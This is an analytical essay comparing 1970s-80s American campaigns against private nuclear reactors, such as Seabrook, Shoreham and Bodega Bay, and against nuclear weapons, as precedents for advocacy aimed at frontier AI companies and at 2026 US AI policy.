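# Campaigns against privately owned nuclear reactors as a precedent for AI advocacy

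## How private utilities built reactors, and who opposed them

In the 1970s and 1980s, citizens' groups in the United States campaigned against nuclear power stations that private electricity companies were building near their homes. They camped on construction sites, argued against the plants in federal hearings, persuaded some governors and county legislatures to withhold cooperation, and fought over who would pay when a plant ran late. The companies abandoned some of the reactors. Others, including Seabrook in New Hampshire, opened years behind schedule and far over budget. The movement had a forerunner in northern California, where a utility gave up a site at Bodega Bay in 1964.

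The companies were investor-owned utilities. Each sold electricity in an assigned territory, at prices that a state utility commission had to approve. At the start of 1967, about 200 of them controlled 75 per cent of American generating capacity, according to *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), a history sponsored by the federal nuclear regulator. Federal projects such as the Tennessee Valley Authority held another 13 per cent, and town systems and cooperatives held most of the rest. Only about seventy utilities were big enough to order a large reactor alone.

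### Why utilities ordered reactors

Utility executives disliked risk. Demand for electricity had been doubling roughly every ten years, and they had met it by building each round of power stations a little larger and more efficient than the last. In the 1950s most of them avoided nuclear power because reactors were expensive and their reliability was unproven.

Low fixed prices persuaded reluctant utilities to buy reactors. In 1963 General Electric, which dominated the reactor business along with Westinghouse, offered a New Jersey utility a complete 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek for a fixed $66 million. General Electric expected to lose money on the deal but hoped to create a market. Over the next three years, it and Westinghouse sold twelve plants on similar "turnkey" terms, meaning that the supplier was to deliver a plant ready to operate, and they lost hundreds of millions of dollars.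 Both then stopped offering fixed prices for whole plants, which left later buyers with much more of the risk of cost overruns.

Utilities still ordered seven reactors in 1965, twenty in 1966, thirty-one in 1967 and seventeen in 1968, by Walker's count. Coal was getting more expensive, and the public had begun to object to its smoke. Utilities had also linked their grids, so a company that built more capacity than it needed could sell the surplus to its neighbours. The federal government helped by enriching the fuel in its own plants and by providing $560 million of accident insurance at a low rate.

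A reactor cost much more to build than a coal plant and less to fuel, so its owner had to spend most of the money before selling any electricity. Early cost estimates were also closer to guesses than to firm quotes, because manufacturers were selling 800- and 1,000-megawatt designs when operating experience was limited to reactors of about 200 megawatts or less.

### Whose agreement a plant needed

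A utility that wanted a reactor needed money from shareholders and lenders, two approvals from the federal licensing body, favourable decisions from its state utility commission, and at least some cooperation from state and local government. Each of these parties could refuse at some point in the process, as the Seabrook project illustrates.

Public Service Company of New Hampshire proposed the plant in 1972 as a pair of reactors that would cost $973 million, according to an Associated Press retrospective in the Sun Journal (2007). No utility of that size could pay that much out of its income, so it had to sell shares and bonds, and return to investors for more money as construction dragged on. Investors could refuse each time without holding a hearing or giving a reason. Lenders had a similar power over the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), which owned the Shoreham reactor in New York.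 When LILCO agreed to give up that plant in 1988, the deal depended on a credit rating good enough to refinance $2 billion of debt, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported.

State and local governments also got involved. In California, for example, the utility commission ruled on whether a company could use its chosen site. New Hampshire's governor, Meldrim Thomson, firmly supported the Seabrook plant. Opponents won a vote against it at a Seabrook town meeting, according to *Clamshell Alliance campaigns against Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant, New Hampshire, 1976-1989*, an entry in Swarthmore College's Global Nonviolent Action Database. The project went ahead anyway.

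A utility also needed federal approval for a reactor. Until 1975 this came from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress had told both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then took over licensing. Congress had split the approval in two in 1954, so a utility needed a construction permit before it built the reactor and an operating licence before it ran it. This let work start while engineers were still settling technical questions, but it also meant that a company could spend the whole cost of a plant before knowing whether it would be allowed to run it.

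To get the permit, the utility filed a preliminary safety report. The regulator's staff and a separate advisory committee of outside reactor experts each reviewed it. A three-member licensing board then held a public hearing and issued a decision. The commissioners could review that decision, and a losing party could go to the federal courts. By 1970 the staff's review alone took more than eighteen months on average.

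Outsiders could take part at the hearing. Anyone could ask to make a "limited appearance", which meant submitting a statement. An intervenor was admitted by the board as a party, with the right to raise issues and question witnesses. Walker explains that this status mattered because the staff and the utility both arrived in favour of the permit. They settled their differences beforehand, and no utility went to a hearing with the staff against it. Any case against the permit therefore had to come from an intervenor. At the operating-licence stage, the law did not require a hearing, so opponents had to ask for one.

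In January 1976, a protester spent thirty-six hours on top of a weather tower at the Seabrook site. The NRC approved the plant's construction permit that July, group demonstrations began within weeks, and police arrested 1,414 people there the following spring. State utility commissions set the prices customers paid, so while a plant was being built they could refuse to pass on part of its cost and leave it with the owners. The Christian Science Monitor's *$1.35 billion penalty sends jolt through nuclear-power industry* describes how New York's commission did this to LILCO in 1985. Seabrook's main owner went bankrupt before the reactor had sold any power.

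The last refusal came from neighboring Massachusetts. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC required plant owners to work out evacuation plans with nearby governments, and the emergency zone around Seabrook, New Hampshire, reached into Massachusetts. When the company had one reactor ready to run in 1986, Governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit a plan. The NRC licensed the reactor anyway in March 1990, after the company had cancelled the second one.

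### Bodega Bay

The dispute at Bodega Bay was much smaller. In 1958 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the country's largest investor-owned utility, announced plans for a power station on Bodega Head, a rocky headland beside a fishing village of 350 people about fifty miles from San Francisco. In 1961 it confirmed that the station would be nuclear. Early opponents worried about the view, the fishing and a planned marine laboratory. Rose Gaffney, a woman in her seventies whose land PG&E was taking by compulsory purchase, called the scheme a crime against humanity.

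Almost nobody in local government agreed with her. *Public Meeting on Bodega Bay Application by PG and E* and a companion memo, both by AEC press officer Rodney Southwick, describe the state utility commission's hearings of March 1962. The county supervisors, the planning commission, the harbour commission and the local labour board all supported the plant, which PG&E expected to cost $61 million, excluding transmission lines. Southwick listed four opponents: Gaffney's lawyer, a San Francisco author, an engineer who objected only to the overhead cables, and a part-time art student. He advised his headquarters to make clear that the AEC did not consider other uses of the land, such as parks. He said this would reduce the number of critics at any public meeting. The utility commission gave PG&E its permit.

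The opposition grew anyway, and it drew an odd mixture of people. Sonoma Magazine's *How Bodega Head Almost Ended Up with a Nuclear Power Plant* lists ranchers, dairymen, former communists, far-right libertarians, musicians, a waitress and a vet. Their organiser, David Pesonen, had worked for the Sierra Club, a large conservation society. Walker writes that he resigned after its leaders objected to his confrontational tactics, while the Global Nonviolent Action Database attributes his departure to frustration at their passivity. Both accounts may well be true. His new group had only about 800 members at the end of 1963.

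Since the AEC would not hear arguments about scenery, Pesonen's group turned to the risk of earthquakes. The site lay within a few hundred feet of the San Andreas fault zone. The group sent aerial photographs to a seismologist, Pierre Saint-Amand, who visited in April 1963 and saw what he took for a major fault in the pit that PG&E was already digging, which did not require a construction permit. The group also appealed to the Interior Secretary, Stewart Udall, whose department included the US Geological Survey. Udall wrote to the AEC's chairman that May to express "grave concern", and gave the letter to the press. In September a Survey geologist and PG&E's own consultant inspected the pit together and found a fault line running into the bedrock. Experts disagreed about whether it was still active.

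PG&E redesigned the plant to sit on a bed of special sand, with three feet of clearance on every side in case the ground moved. In October 1964 the AEC's advisory committee accepted the design, but the AEC's regulatory staff rejected it, saying nobody could test it. California's governor told reporters that PG&E should go somewhere else. The company withdrew three days after the AEC published the two opinions. By then it had dug a hole seventy-three feet deep and spent $4 million, less than a tenth of the planned cost.

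Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), attributes the cancellation to local protests. Walker more cautiously concludes that the protests played an important part that nobody can measure. The regulatory staff found Pesonen's group annoying and listened to the Geological Survey instead, but the group had influenced Udall, who had some influence on the Survey. Walker's conclusion seems right, but it also mattered that the campaigners got qualified people to look closely at the rock, which had a fault in it. On a sounder site, the same effort might have achieved very little.

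### Six campaigns compared

Costs are in the dollars of the time, and those for Diablo Canyon, Midland and Marble Hill are approximate.

| Plant and main owner | Main opponents | Methods | First cost | Final cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodega Bay, California (PG&E) | Rose Gaffney; Pesonen's association | State hearings, press work, outside experts, appeals to federal officials | $61 million | $4 million spent | PG&E withdrew in 1964, before any federal permit |
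| Seabrook, New Hampshire (Public Service Company of New Hampshire) | Clamshell Alliance; townspeople; Massachusetts | Town vote, legal challenges, site occupations, refusal of evacuation plans | $973 million for two reactors | $6.5 billion for one | Opened in 1990 |
| Shoreham, New York (LILCO) | Shoreham Opponents Coalition; Suffolk County; New York State | Mass protest, lobbying, refusal of evacuation plans | $65–75 million for a smaller reactor | $5.3–6 billion | LILCO finished and tested it; it never sold power |
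| Diablo Canyon, California (PG&E) | Mothers for Peace; Abalone Alliance | Licensing intervention, blockades | Under $400 million | Over $5 billion | Both reactors opened, in 1985 and 1986 |
| Midland, Michigan (Consumers Power) | Mary Sinclair and local intervenors | Licensing intervention, court appeals | Under $400 million | About $4 billion spent | Owner abandoned it unfinished in 1984 |
| Marble Hill, Indiana (Public Service Indiana) | Save the Valley; Paddlewheel Alliance | Licensing intervention, site protests | About $1.4 billion | About $2.5 billion spent | Owner abandoned it unfinished in 1984 |

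These famous fights are a small sample, since utilities ordered seventy-five reactors between 1965 and 1968 alone. PG&E appears twice because it lost at Bodega Bay and later opened two reactors farther down the coast.

The size of Shoreham's cost overrun depends on which early estimate is used. LIPA, the public authority that took the plant over, gives a first estimate of $65 million. The final bill was more than eighty times that, but the estimate was for a 540-megawatt reactor, which LILCO later enlarged to 820 megawatts. The Christian Science Monitor calculated an overrun of a little over ten times from the 1973 estimate, made when LILCO got its construction permit.

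The final cost figure also kept changing. It was $4.2–4.5 billion in mid-1985 and $5.3 billion in May 1988, when the Los Angeles Times, in *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*, reported that LILCO would hand the plant over for one dollar. LIPA puts it at nearly $5.5 billion, and the anti-nuclear group NIRS gives roughly the same figure. LILCO had finished building in 1984, so much of the later rise was probably carrying cost, the interest and return that accumulate on money already spent while a plant earns nothing. LILCO claimed $5.6 billion for construction, according to the New York State Comptroller, and reported a further $965 million for decommissioning, closure and property costs. Many accounts give a round $6 billion, which falls between LILCO's construction figure and the total of its two figures, about $6.6 billion.

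The first cost estimate for Seabrook was $900 million according to NIRS and $973 million according to the Associated Press. Both figures were for two reactors, but the company opened only one, so the cost per reactor rose about thirteenfold before adjusting for inflation.

People who worry about artificial intelligence have taken an interest in this history because private companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and some advocates want to slow that work or attach conditions to it. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, studied nuclear power as part of a project on technologies that people passed up despite strong incentives to pursue them. Heninger concludes, among other things, that small groups of advocates can block individual projects and build national movements on that success. This has obvious appeal for a small movement facing very large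 companies. But a utility could not sell any nuclear electricity until investors, regulators and many local officials had agreed to its plans, and the campaigners worked by getting one or another of them to stop cooperating. The precedent is most useful to AI advocates if the companies they oppose depend on other people's agreement in a similar way.

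## Choosing the precedent: reactors or the bomb

Writers who compare AI with nuclear technology usually mean weapons and the treaties that limit them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four groups: the first years of atomic energy, strategy between rival powers, international bodies and treaties, and domestic safety rules. The works on safety rules discuss power stations, mainly as a model for regulators, but none of the groups covers citizens' campaigns.

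Americans campaigned against both reactors and the bomb, but the two groups of campaigners had to persuade different people. The reactor campaigns are therefore the better guide for an advocate who wants to change what an AI company does, and the bomb campaigns are better for one who wants governments to agree on limits.

### What makes a precedent fit

Critics of the nuclear analogy say that AI is too unlike a nuclear weapon for the comparison to help. Hatz answers that authors often use the analogy in ways that need little similarity. Some borrow concepts, as when one group turned "mutual assured destruction" into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rival powers deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI infrastructure. Others look for warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Still others cite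 such plans to show that serious people once considered very ambitious ideas.

That is a fair defence of those uses, but an advocate who wants to copy a method needs a precedent closer to their own case. If blocking a construction site worked because the owner had to pay interest during the delay, it will work again only on an owner who loses money from delay. The two cases can differ in most other ways.

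Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, suggests how to look for a match. People often compare AI with electricity or the printing press, which spread everywhere in the end. Harrison objects that individual tinkerers developed those technologies, while large companies are building frontier AI during a rivalry between the United States and China. The proposed framework has two parts:

- **Drivers of development:** who is building the technology, what academic, strategic and commercial value it has, how much lobbying power the companies have, and what the public would lose by going without it.
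- **Motives for restraint:** whether people fear present or future harm, whether they fear a catastrophe, whether some event has already demonstrated the danger, and how much the public benefits.

Harrison applied this to geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and genetically modified crops. The nuclear power case was mainly about Germany, where Harrison guessed that protests raised the chance of a phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points.

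Those numbers deserve little weight. Harrison spent two to four hours on each case, warned that important facts might be missing, and disclosed having taken part in AI protests. Harrison also looked for cases where protest might have mattered, so we cannot tell from the list how often protest works. The questions are more useful, but they don't include whose agreement the builder needed, which was the most important question at Seabrook and Shoreham.

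### The argument for reactors

The case for preferring reactors as a precedent has five steps:

1. A private company decided whether to build a reactor, and it expected to earn a return.
2. The company needed money and consents from people it did not control.
3. Citizens could reach those people.
4. Governments built the bomb, and they needed few such consents.
5. Frontier AI developers resemble the utilities in the ways that steps 1 to 3 describe.

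Private companies did mostly make the decision. PG&E, for example, both chose Bodega Head and gave it up. But unlike an ordinary business, a utility had a monopoly in its territory, and its commission let it earn a return on its rate base, the investment that customers paid for through their bills. If it cancelled a reactor, it could burn coal or buy power from a neighbouring utility, and its customers could not switch to another supplier. Managers could therefore abandon a plant and stay in business, at least if they had not yet spent much on the plant.

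Utilities needed other people's money and consent, but the federal government helped them so much that reactors start to look like a state project. It paid for much of the early research, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what a reactor's owner and suppliers could owe after an accident.

Manufacturers and utilities had told Congress that they would not go ahead without this protection. Insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. A study for the Atomic Energy Commission that year estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Under the act, the government added $500 million to the insurers' $60 million and capped the amount all victims together could recover at the total of $560 million, which was 8 per cent of the estimated property damage.

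In 1978 opponents of two Duke Power plants in the Carolinas challenged the limit before the Supreme Court. They argued that the company could not finish the plants without the limit. The Court accepted that this was likely but upheld the limit.

So private reactors existed partly because Congress had decided that they should. But Price-Anderson covered accidents, not the interest on a half-built plant or the overruns that a utility commission refused to let a company charge to customers, which is how LILCO and the owners of Seabrook lost their money. The state had taken over one large risk and left investors with the risks that campaigners could make worse. Opponents could also lobby Congress, which had to renew the act periodically, though they never got it repealed.

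Citizens could apply to join a licensing hearing or vote against a governor, but banks were much harder to influence. Officials they reached were not always persuaded, as Bodega Bay's early opponents found. Having so many people to try helped Seabrook's opponents, who failed with one governor and later succeeded with another. But a refusal often delayed a reactor without stopping it, and Seabrook still opened.

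### The campaigns against the bomb

The builders of the bomb faced fewer obstacles than the owners of private reactors. During the Second World War, the US Army took land in Tennessee and Washington State, moved the residents out, and spent about $2 billion on a project that most members of Congress knew nothing about. The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium reactors, but the government covered its costs and paid it a fee of one dollar, so it had no profit to protect. After the war Congress voted openly on weapons budgets, but no outside board held licensing hearings and no lender could refuse to refinance the programme.

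Local opposition could sometimes obstruct a weapons programme, because weapons have to be based or tested somewhere. In 1981 the Reagan administration dropped a plan to move missiles among thousands of shelters in Nevada and Utah, after ranchers and the Mormon church objected. It later put fifty of the missiles in existing silos in Wyoming. In Soviet Kazakhstan, protesters forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests scheduled for 1989, according to Harrison. But the two largest American campaigns had to win over the national government.

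The test-ban campaign grew out of fear of fallout. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died that September. Scientists soon found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk. Volunteers in St Louis collected children's baby teeth to measure how much the children had absorbed. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) ran newspaper advertisements, and in November 1961 tens of thousands of women joined a one-day strike for peace.

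To get a treaty, the campaigners had to persuade the president, who then needed the agreement of the Soviet leader and two-thirds of the Senate. The campaigners had almost no influence in Moscow, although Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev.

Inspection was the main obstacle. Each government could detect explosions in the air from outside the other's territory, but an underground test could look like a small earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviets offered three. In the summer of 1963 they left underground tests out of the deal and banned the rest. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, after the administration promised the military chiefs that underground testing would continue.

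The treaty stopped American and Soviet tests from putting fallout in the air, which was what had worried most of the public. It did not slow the arms race much. France and China refused to sign, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. With less fallout to fear, many supporters lost interest.

The Nuclear Freeze campaign asked for more. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Campaigners collected several million signatures and won referendums in nine states, by Harrison's account. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York in June 1982. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected a similar one that October. The United States began deploying new missiles in Western Europe the following month.

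The Freeze seems to have changed how Reagan talked, though he never accepted the freeze itself. He first suggested that the Soviets were manipulating the protesters, but later told the protesters "I'm with you". In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Harrison thinks this shift prepared the way for the treaties of 1987 and 1991, which cut medium-range and strategic weapons, and guesses that protests made such treaties 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. Researchers have compared the peace and antinuclear movements statistically, but this figure is a guess about a complicated decade. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, surely mattered a great deal too.

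When the Senate refused, Freeze campaigners had no utility commission or neighbouring governor to turn to. They could only keep trying to shift public opinion and wait for the two governments to change their minds.

### How closely AI companies resemble utilities

A handful of private companies build the most capable AI models, hoping to profit from them. Hatz lists the dominant role of private industry as one of the main differences that scholars see between AI and early nuclear technology. These companies can also refuse the government, which a government weapons laboratory could hardly do. In 2026 Anthropic would not let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Officials penalized it heavily by putting it on a supply-chain blacklist.

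Like utilities, AI companies depend on outside capital. They need permits for their data centres, but they do not need anything like a construction permit or an operating licence for a model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing. A company might give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The order expressly rules out compulsory licences or permits for developing or releasing models, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing Voluntary Federal Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

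Without a licence there is no licensing hearing, so an opponent has no right to question a company's witnesses about a model. Officials and the leading companies met at the White House in August to clear up confusion about the government's AI framework, which the government kept private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). In September a coalition of groups asked for its release, arguing that Congress needed to see the framework while considering its own rules (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Reactor opponents could at least attend the hearings, even if the staff and the utility had already agreed.

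AI companies also have more to lose by stopping than utilities did. Harrison says DuPont came to support limits on ozone-damaging chemicals once it expected to profit from substitutes, but sees no obvious substitute for a frontier model. An AI company that holds back a model may lose customers to a competitor within weeks. But it has no captive customers whose bills a commission can raise to cover a delay, so its owners would bear more of the cost.

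The table compares the three cases on the points that matter most to a campaigner.

| | Privately owned reactors | The bomb | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to build | Utility managers | National governments | Company managers |
| Who pays | Shareholders, lenders, then customers | Taxpayers | Investors and customers |
| Federal approval | Construction permit and operating licence | The government approves its own programme | No licence; voluntary testing |
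| Public hearing on the technology's safety | Yes, before a licensing board | No | No |
| Who gains if the builder stops | Mostly other sources of electricity | Rival states | Rival companies and perhaps rival states |
| Where the worst harm would fall | Mainly the surrounding region | Worldwide | Possibly worldwide |

So the argument for using reactors as the precedent holds up well on ownership and money. It is weaker on consents and public access, because AI has no federal counterpart to the licensing system where reactor opponents did so much of their work.

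### The government moves closer

The American government became much more involved with AI companies during 2026. If it ends up directing their work, the bomb will become a better comparison.

The American government has already shown that it can stop a company from offering a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Officials worried that users could get around the safeguards on cybersecurity work. Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, LBC reported. Two days before the order,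 Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks. The decision came without a public hearing, so there was no proceeding for an intervenor to join.

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after his preferred term for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring worked, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of each company's board review the results. The agreement is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and it has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

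Officials met the companies again on 3 December and agreed the dates reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies were to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they were to have minimum standards for their controls and would "aim" to hold the board committee meetings. They agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

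On 4 October, Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge and said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) describes how the Force soon told companies to report incidents, and Baker Botts says it is considering how existing liability law might apply to them. The Justice Department announced its own task force in November. It will coordinate prosecutions and advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the founding memo quoted in National Law Review's *The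 Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

AI is still not a government project like the bomb, because the companies choose what to build and raise their own money. If anything, the Force resembles the old Atomic Energy Commission, since its job is to keep America ahead in AI while also studying the dangers. The Commission was close to the industry too, but opponents could still use its procedures, because a reactor needed a permit and the Commission had to hold a hearing before issuing one. The accord includes people who might object to a model, but the companies appoint them.

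This could change quickly. After the November midterm elections, Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expected the new Democratic majorities in Congress to investigate AI companies. A law that required licences and public hearings would make AI much more like reactors. If the government took over training for military purposes, AI would be more like the bomb. Hatz similarly says of the research she reviewed that the most relevant comparison may change faster than scholars can study it.

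### The international race

The strongest reason to prefer the bomb as a precedent is that AI involves a race between countries. In the 1950s some members of Congress worried that Britain and the Soviet Union were getting ahead in civilian nuclear power, but by the time of Seabrook no utility could seriously claim that cancelling a reactor would help a foreign rival dominate the world. An AI company can make that claim about China, and the American government agrees with it. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

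The possible harm differs as well. The people of Bodega Bay could protect themselves by stopping one plant. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says that someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power stations are about twice as bad as one. For that person, every cancellation helps. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, restraining AI as successfully as people restrained nuclear power would not be enough.

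This seriously limits what advocates can learn from the reactor campaigns, because the world may be no safer if one company stops and its competitors carry on. But it does not make the test-ban campaign a better guide to influencing a company. Some aims are also worthwhile even if only one company changes, such as getting it to accept tougher audits, drop a dangerous use or move a data centre away from people's homes.

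Advocates who want countries to stop racing need an agreement between states. The first talks have begun. The White House said in September that a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

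After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement concerns how armies use AI and would not stop anyone from training a more powerful model. At the same summit Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two governments were still arguing about chips and export controls.

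The incident channel has a hopeful parallel in the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, about six weeks before they signed the test ban. But the hotline limited no weapons, and the Cuban missile crisis had just badly frightened both superpowers. One work in Hatz's review argues that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both saw a benefit in restraint. According to the same work, the major powers probably won't reach a comparable agreement on AI until they share some idea of what a stable situation would look like. I see little evidence in the Shenzhen talks that they do.

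### Matching the precedent to the aim

The reactor campaigns are the precedent to use when an advocate wants one company to delay a data centre or accept an outside audit. The company's managers will make that decision, and they depend on investors, customers and local officials. The advocate should list those people and consider which of them would listen.

The right precedent for a national rule covering every American developer is harder to choose. Reactor opponents already had a licensing law, which Congress had passed in 1954 for its own reasons. AI advocates would have to win one first, so the Freeze may be more instructive than Seabrook. The Freeze had millions of supporters and won a vote in the House, but it did not bind the president.

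For an agreement between states, the test ban is the better model. Its supporters complained of a harm that parents could understand and scientists could measure, and they asked for a ban that each government could check from a distance. Checking is likely to be difficult for AI too. A reactor is easy to recognise, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Hatz reports that many scholars consider software too hard to monitor and would track advanced chips instead. As in 1963, governments might agree to limit only what they can verify.

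Kennedy and Khrushchev could keep their promise by giving orders to their own weapons programmes. An American president who promised to limit frontier AI would have to make private companies comply, and would probably need licences, inspections and the power to refuse permission. Advocates who want a treaty therefore have a reason to seek the kind of domestic controls that reactor opponents learned to use.

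## Occupying the construction site

Before they started trespassing, Seabrook's opponents had given evidence at the licensing hearings and won votes in several coastal towns, but the licensing board approved the construction permit on 29 June 1976. Within three weeks some of them had founded the Clamshell Alliance, named after the shellfish in the local marshes, and planned to stop the plant by occupying the site. The Clamshell Alliance's *Taking Direct Action* gives the founding date as 18 July, while The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Disobedience at Seabrook*, published in May 1977, gives 13 July.

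Two earlier protests encouraged the Clamshell Alliance. In 1974 Sam Lovejoy knocked down a weather tower at a proposed reactor site in Montague, Massachusetts, gave himself up, and turned his trial into a debate about nuclear power. The court acquitted him on a technicality, and two years later the utility postponed the plant indefinitely. The bigger inspiration was Wyhl in West Germany, where 28,000 people forced their way onto a reactor site in 1975. Protesters held it for more than a year, and the plant never went ahead. Downey (1986), who attended Alliance meetings as part of the research for *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity*, says its members hoped to repeat Wyhl's success at Seabrook.

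### How the Alliance worked

Two trainers from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, taught the first occupiers how to stay nonviolent when police moved in. By the spring of 1977 the Alliance required everyone who planned to occupy the site to attend a training session of five to seven hours. A man and a woman who had taken part in an earlier occupation led each session, taking 15 to 20 recruits through discussions, role plays and songs.

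Recruits then joined an affinity group, usually of eight to fifteen people, who camped, marched and made decisions together. One member acted as medic, another dealt with the press, and a third watched for anyone trying to cause trouble. A fourth stayed off the site to bring food and arrange legal help. The groups carried supplies for up to four days.

The Alliance made decisions by consensus, so a proposal passed only if nobody objected. During an occupation, each affinity group sent a "spoke", or spokesperson, to a central meeting. Between occupations, spokes from the regions met as a Coordinating Committee and were supposed to consult their regions on important questions before agreeing to anything. The Alliance had no president, which confused reporters. Its meetings had a facilitator and a "vibes-watcher", who monitored the mood and whether the men were talking most.

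Downey thinks that members saw consensus as more than a way of running meetings. They saw nuclear power as a means for industry and government to dominate ordinary people, and they wanted their own organisation to be free of such domination. That made it hard to change the consensus rule when it stopped working.

The organisers also told the authorities their plans, though their own accounts differ on how much they disclosed. The Clamshell Alliance's *Seabrook* says that the police, the National Guard and the company received all the plans for the 1977 occupation. According to *Taking Direct Action*, the organisers withheld the exact routes and the farms where people would camp. The second account is more specific and probably right.

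This openness helped when Governor Thomson and the state's largest newspaper, the Manchester Union-Leader, accused the Alliance of planning violence. Shortly before the occupation, Alliance representatives asked Thomson for any information he had about violent members, and he had none. The Alliance had already published rules banning weapons, drugs, alcohol and property damage.

### From 18 arrests to 1,414

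On 1 August 1976, 18 people walked down the railway line onto the site. Some carried saplings to replant the marsh. The organisers limited the group to New Hampshire residents because they wanted the first protest to be clearly local. The police dragged them away and held them overnight.

Guy Chichester, a carpenter who helped found the Alliance, had already explained the plan for growth. If the police arrested 20 people, he said, 200 would come back, and if they arrested 200, 2,000 would. Three weeks later about 180 people from across New England went onto the site for 75 minutes, and the police arrested nearly all of them. The organisers then waited until spring so they could train ten times as many people.

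About 2,000 people reached the site on Saturday 30 April 1977, coming from four directions, including across the marsh. About 300 state troopers stood inside a fenced compound and let them occupy the dirt car park next to it. The protesters put up tents in rows, with streets wide enough for medical vans, and dug latrines that they named after the governor. On Sunday the police started arresting everyone who had stayed, 1,414 people in all. The Los Angeles Times' *20 Years Later, Nuke Protesters Do It Again* (1997) calls this the largest mass arrest in American history up to then, but police in Washington had arrested about 7,000 anti-war protesters in one day in May 1971.

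The state put its prisoners in five National Guard armouries and several county jails. Many refused to pay bail. Robin Thompson spent eleven days in the Manchester armoury eating canned peas and singing "We Shall Overcome", according to The Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* (2017). Others ran workshops on nuclear power and put on a talent show with guardsmen as judges. About half the prisoners left early, but more than 500 were still inside when the state gave up and let them go on 13 May.

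### Work, costs and attention

An occupation can physically stop construction if enough people stay for long enough, but the Seabrook occupations never did. Federal regulators had already halted work before the April 1977 protest because the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the cooling system would harm marine life, according to HISTORY.com's *Over 2,000 protesters occupy the Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant construction site* (2023). The occupiers held a car park beside the idle site for about a day. At Wyhl, the crowd that first broke in was about fourteen times as large as the one at Seabrook, and protesters stayed for more than a year.

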